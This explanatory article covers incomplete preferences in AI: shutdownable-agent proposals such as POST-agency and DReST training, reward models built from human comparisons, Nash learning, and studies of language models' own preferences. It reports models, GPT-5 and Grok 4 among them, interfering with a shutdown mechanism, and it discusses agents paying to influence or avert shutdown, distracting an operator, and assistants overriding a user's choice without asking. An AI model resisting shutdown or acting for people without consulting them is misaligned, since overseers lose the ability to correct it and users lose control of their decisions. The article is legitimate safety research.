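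A single reward makes it difficult to get an agent to accept being shut down, because the agent usually gets more reward by staying on. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down when they started the next one. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

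*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would prefer collecting six coins to five before an early shutdown, and ten to nine in a full run, but it would have no preference between any short run and any long one.

The short and long runs must be incomparable rather than equal, or the agent would have no reason to collect the extra coin. No single score for whole runs can represent these preferences, for the same reason that no single score can rank Law, Better-paid law and Music.

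Thornley proves that such preferences, together with some other conditions, make an agent ignore how likely each length is. Suppose it can pay one coin to reduce the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10%.

| Action | Coins if shut down early | Coins in a full run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Pay to make shutdown unlikely | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

An agent that maximises its average number of coins pays to interfere with the button. Thornley's agent compares short runs only with other short runs, and long runs only with other long runs. Paying would cost it a coin in either case, so it doesn't interfere.

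The same attitude could make an agent careless. If falling off a cliff also counted as ending a run early, a delivery robot would not give up a coin to avoid the fall. To prevent this, the designer would have to count only a shutdown by the operator as ending a run early. Wentworth also worries that an agent might behave as if its preferences were complete once it has settled on a plan.

### Training agents to be neutral

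Thornley and colleagues produce these preferences by giving agents a smaller reward each time they repeat a run length within a group of runs. They call this a "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", or DReST. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Thornley and colleagues measure performance relative to the length of the run, so collecting all the coins in a short run can count as much as collecting all of them in a long one.

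Suppose a full set of coins earns 1, and each earlier run of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.9. Over four runs, an agent that always chooses the short length earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. An agent that chooses either length with equal probability before each run earns 3.71 on average. Two runs of each length would earn 3.80, but the agent cannot tell which of the four runs it is on, so it cannot plan to alternate. It does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as many coins as it can.

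DReST is itself a single reward, but for a group of runs, whereas the incomplete preferences concern individual runs. A designer can therefore train an agent with one number without giving it a complete ranking of the outcomes it will choose between.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, simple agents trained in this way learned to move around small grids, collect coins effectively and vary the length of their runs. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained more advanced agents and two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On new tests, the agents collected coins 11% or 18% more effectively than conventionally trained ones, depending on the learning method. The language models also took an unfamiliar test in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred.

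| Result on the shutdown test | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | Fell from 0.62 to 0.30 | Fell from 0.42 to 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer | Fell from 0.59 to 0.01 | Fell from 0.53 to 0.00 |

The second row's near-complete success is overstated, because a model that picks its answers at random does not always give the most likely one. Qwen would still give something up to influence shutdown about 30% of the time, whereas a fully neutral agent never would.

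*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (June 2026) reports the latest results, from four language models. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models trained with a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought little expected gain. The training therefore carries over only partly to a new situation, and it works better when there is little to gain from influencing shutdown. Agents would also need to avoid influencing shutdown during long, valuable tasks, when they have the most to gain by staying on.

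### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues propose an agent that compares options first by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers its task only to break ties. The person may tell the agent to stop or to continue, and it should do whichever they say.

No fixed bonus for obedience guarantees that an agent will obey. If obeying is worth 1,000 coins, an agent that can collect 1,001 by disobeying will disobey. Benavoli and colleagues therefore make obedience infinitely more important than the task. This violates Continuity, because no number of coins makes up for even a small chance of disobedience. Thornley's proposal violates Completeness instead. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that their method could also make a language model put its developer's instructions above its user's.

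Giving obedience absolute priority can make an agent neglect its task. If the agent ranks options first by their probability of obedience, it will give up any number of coins to raise that probability from 99.98% to 99.99%. It might spend all its time checking that the button works. The designer could treat all probabilities above some threshold as equal, but would then have to choose the threshold.

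The agent may also be able to influence whether anyone tells it to stop. Suppose it would obey perfectly either way. The two cases then tie on obedience, and if task performance breaks the tie, the agent has a reason to distract the person before they reach the button. The designer would need a further rule against this. Thornley's proposal deals with that incentive directly, because distracting the person would replace a short run with a long one, and the agent has no preference between them.

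## Learning a score from people's comparisons

Nobody can write down a reward for every answer a language model might give, so developers usually learn one from people's choices. The usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
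3. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that people in the first step usually have to pick one of the answers, even if they cannot compare them.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person chooses A is:

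P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 give A a 73% chance, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Equal scores give 50%.

Developers fit the scores by working backwards from people's choices. Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1. The gap between the two scores is then the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If people also choose B over C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 2.2. The formula then predicts that people will choose A over C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two.

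This makes the method economical, but like any single score, it leaves no room for incomparable answers or cycles.

### What an even split can mean

When many people split evenly between Law and Music, they may consider the two careers equally good, they may find them incomparable, or half may firmly prefer Law and the other half Music. The two careers get equal scores in all three cases.

Real data can contain such groups. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reanalysed answers from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. They estimated that 59% of people's comparisons followed a ranking that protects children and pregnant women. Another 26% followed one that sacrifices them to protect doctors and executives, and the rest followed a third ranking. A single set of scores averages the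 three rankings.

An improved option can show that an even split is not a tie, but the formula has no way to represent the result. Suppose people split evenly between Music and each of the law careers, while 90% choose Better-paid law over Law. If developers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores make these predictions:

| Choice | Actual share | Predicted share |
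|---|---|---|
| Better-paid law over Law | 90% | 76% |
| Better-paid law over Music | 50% | 64% |
| Music over Law | 50% | 64% |

The scores understate the one clear preference and add two that people do not have. Collecting more of the same comparisons would not help, because the formula causes the errors.

### A cycle that looks like a tie

Suppose people compare each pair of three answers, A, B and C, ten times. They choose A over B eight times, B over C eight times, and C over A eight times.

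With the best-fitting scores, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Here every answer wins 10 of its 20 comparisons, eight against one rival and two against the other. If the scores differed, the formula would predict more than 10 wins for the highest-scoring answer. All three scores must therefore be equal, so the formula predicts an even split for every pair, although people favoured one answer by 8 to 2 each time.

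If developers compare some pairs more often than others, the fitted scores can rank the options even though people's choices form a cycle. Suppose developers collect 100 comparisons of A with B, people again choose A 80% of the time, and the data for the other two pairs stay the same. The best-fitting scores then put A first, C second and B last. They predict that people will choose A over C 64% of the time, but people actually choose C 80% of the time. If developers had instead compared B with C 100 times, B would have come first.

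### Why forced choices look like mistakes

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person choosing between incomparable options can appear irrational when a system assumes a single utility function. In their model, the person has two utility functions and combines them with a weight that varies a little at random from one choice to the next, because nothing fixes it exactly.

Suppose the career chooser's weight on pay averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it nearly always falls between 0.4 and 0.7. Law beats Music only when the weight exceeds 0.556, so the chooser picks Law about 46% of the time and Music about 54%. They always pick Better-paid law over Law, because no weight makes the lower salary better.

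A system built on a single utility function will treat a person's switches between choosing Law and choosing Music as errors. The apparent error rate will be high when one option is better on pay and the other on fulfilment, and zero when one option dominates.

This matters if the system can act on the chooser's behalf. Suppose the chooser has a law contract, and an automated assistant can switch them to Music, leave them in Law or ask. At the average weight, Law scores 5.75 and Music 5.80. If the assistant asks, the chooser will pick Law 46% of the time, so the expected score is only about 5.78. An assistant that is certain of these scores will therefore switch them without asking, even though staying in Law would not have been a mistake.

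Part of the remedy is for the assistant to track its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned a single utility function from 30 error-prone choices. An assistant that kept only its best estimate never asked the person.

The other part of the remedy is to let people say that options are incomparable. The assistant then learns several utility functions and treats one action as better than another only if it does better on all of them. Music pays less than Law, so switching without asking is no longer better than asking. If the person is rational, asking is then never worse than the alternatives, though the assistant may still be allowed to act alone. The remedy needs both parts because, if the person really does make mistakes and the assistant is certain of its estimates, acting alone is again better than asking.

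The result also depends on the person's weight varying between comparisons. Someone who settled every hard comparison with a weight of 0.55 would look perfectly rational, and the assistant would have no sign that any of the options were incomparable.

### Allowing people to answer "cannot compare"

When people decline to choose, developers often discard the comparison. Drago and colleagues instead extend the Bradley-Terry formula to four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Each answer gets its own score, and its probability is e raised to that score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores.

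With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's lead on each. For Law against Music, d₁ is 4 (pay) and d₂ is −5 (fulfilment). The last column uses α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, though developers would normally fit these settings to the data.

| Answer | Score | Chance for Law against Music |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | (d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2 | 2% |
| Second is better | −(d₁ + d₂) ÷ 2 | 6% |
| Equal | α | 9% |
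| Incomparable | γ × \|d₁ − d₂\| ÷ √2 + β | 83% |

The chance that someone judges the two careers incomparable rises as the conflict between pay and fulfilment grows. If the first career instead scored higher on both, by 4 points on pay and 5 on fulfilment, there would be a 96% chance that someone would prefer it.

Drago and colleagues prove that developers can recover two objectives from enough answers of this kind, but cannot tell which is which or how strongly they conflict. Policies that maximise a positively weighted sum of the learned objectives are then undominated on the real ones. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of scores fit the same answers, so developers cannot recover each objective separately. They also need to know the number of objectives in advance.

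Fitting the scores is harder too. With the ordinary formula and simple scores, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Drago and colleagues prove that this isn't true for any formula that treats "incomparable" sensibly, so a fitting method may stop at a poor solution. They illustrate their approach in a small grid world, not with a language model, so its practical benefit is still unclear.

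### Nash learning

Another approach still forces people to choose between answers but doesn't assume that their choices reflect a single score for each answer. Developers train a model to predict how often people choose one answer over another, then look for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as Nash learning from human feedback, named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory.

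Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores put A first because of its large win over B, so a language model that maximised the score would always answer A, even though people prefer C to A. The Nash solution is to answer A and B one time in six each, and C the rest of the time. People would choose this mixture over any single answer half the time.

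In practice, developers also keep the new policy close to the original language model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, describes a game between two policies:

Result for the first policy = its win rate − τ × (its distance from the original) + τ × (the rival's distance from the original)

The first policy tries to maximise this result and the second tries to minimise it. A larger τ keeps both closer to the original.

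Nash learning also handles the three careers better than a single score does. If people split evenly between Music and each law career but 90% choose Better-paid law over Law, the Nash solutions without the distance penalty are exactly the mixtures of the two maximal careers, Better-paid law and Music. However, the method still uses forced choices, which don't show whether people regard these two careers as equal or incomparable.

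*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game from two policies to many and reports consistently better results than earlier Nash methods on instruction-following tests. This comparison does not show how much developers gain by giving up a single score, because the earlier methods don't use one either. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes an alternative that also works directly from a graph of people's comparisons, so it can preserve cycles.

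If developers push a language model too hard towards a high predicted score, the quality of its answers can fall while the score keeps rising. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) notes that models of pairwise preference, which do not use such a score, are still vulnerable to this kind of failure.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models in place of people to compare answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used two OpenAI models to compare answers from three other models at a time. They presented each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position.

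GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive for 4% to 8% of instructions, and this happened most often when the three models being compared were similar in quality. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% whatever the quality of the models. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not distinguish good answers from bad ones and that its verdicts mostly reflected biases such as position bias.

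A popular test ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking changed with the choice of baseline. When they compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores, the correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of 20 models contained no cycles when averaged over the instructions. A single score can be a good summary when cycles are rare and mostly cancel out, though it may still rank the models wrongly for a particular instruction.

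Changing the judge's instructions seems to help little. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier work tried six different prompts and found only limited improvement. It proposes removing inconsistent comparisons from the data used to train judges.

### Whether models have complete preferences of their own

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have consistent preferences about the world. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to choose the outcome they preferred by answering only "A" or "B".

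Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their answers depended less on how the researchers presented the question. The chance that three random outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models' preferences become more complete and more transitive as models grow.

The evidence for completeness is weaker than the evidence for transitivity because a model could not answer that it had no ranking. If it always answered "A", regardless of which outcome was listed first, the researchers' method would record an even split and treat the outcomes as tied. Decisive answers do not prove that preferences exist either, since an arbitrary fixed weight would also produce them. But a model that picked at random between unranked outcomes would not answer decisively, so the results suggest that larger models pick at random less often.

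Later forced-choice studies mostly agree. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), scores fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry them out, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

### Tests that allow other answers

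Models often decline to choose between two values when they are not forced to. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of comparisons received one of these two answers.

"Depends" does not always mean that two values are incomparable. Someone who ranks privacy above truthfulness in some situations and below it in others might reasonably ask for details before answering. Still, forcing an answer seems to have lost information. When Mahajan and colleagues ranked the values using only the comparisons in which a model picked a value without being forced to, the ranking matched the model's choices in detailed dilemmas much better. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7.

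*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested models with improved options. They took 100 statements, most of them close to those in *Utility Engineering*, and used a language model to write three better and three worse versions of each. They then had the models compare all seven versions with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one.

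| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, which counts against coherence simply growing with size. The standard is strict, because a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. More importantly, these failures are not evidence of incomparability, because a model that could not rank two statements might choose every version equally often and so pass.

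Chawla and colleagues asked whether one ranking with random errors could explain models' choices. Under any such ranking, a model that chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. They tested seven openly available models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In nearly every case, the models' choices broke this rule by more than random error could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the question fixed.

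A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, especially for the dilemmas and half-lives. But several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. One model placed Denver third among 50 cities by population in some of its rankings and 41st in another, which is confusion about a fact. A chooser whose weight varies within a permissible range would also look like a mixture of rankings. The study is therefore evidence against a single score for these models, but it doesn't show what should replace it.

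### Filling gaps in a user's preferences

A model that chooses for someone else also needs to recognise when that person's preferences do not determine the choice. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models released in 2025 a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. In some cases the ranking did not determine an answer, because neither bundle was at least as good as the other item by item.

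All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it had only that item and the other bundle had 20. They seldom labeled this an assumption. A user who saw only the recommendation would not know that the model had filled a gap in their preferences.

The models differed when given a partial ranking and asked about two of its items. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to rank pairs whose order the information didn't determine, or to reject the question as badly specified. GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's open model made the opposite mistake and often called a pair incomparable when a chain of preferences linked the two items. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini identify the undetermined pairs, but led Claude to choose that answer when the ranking did determine the order.
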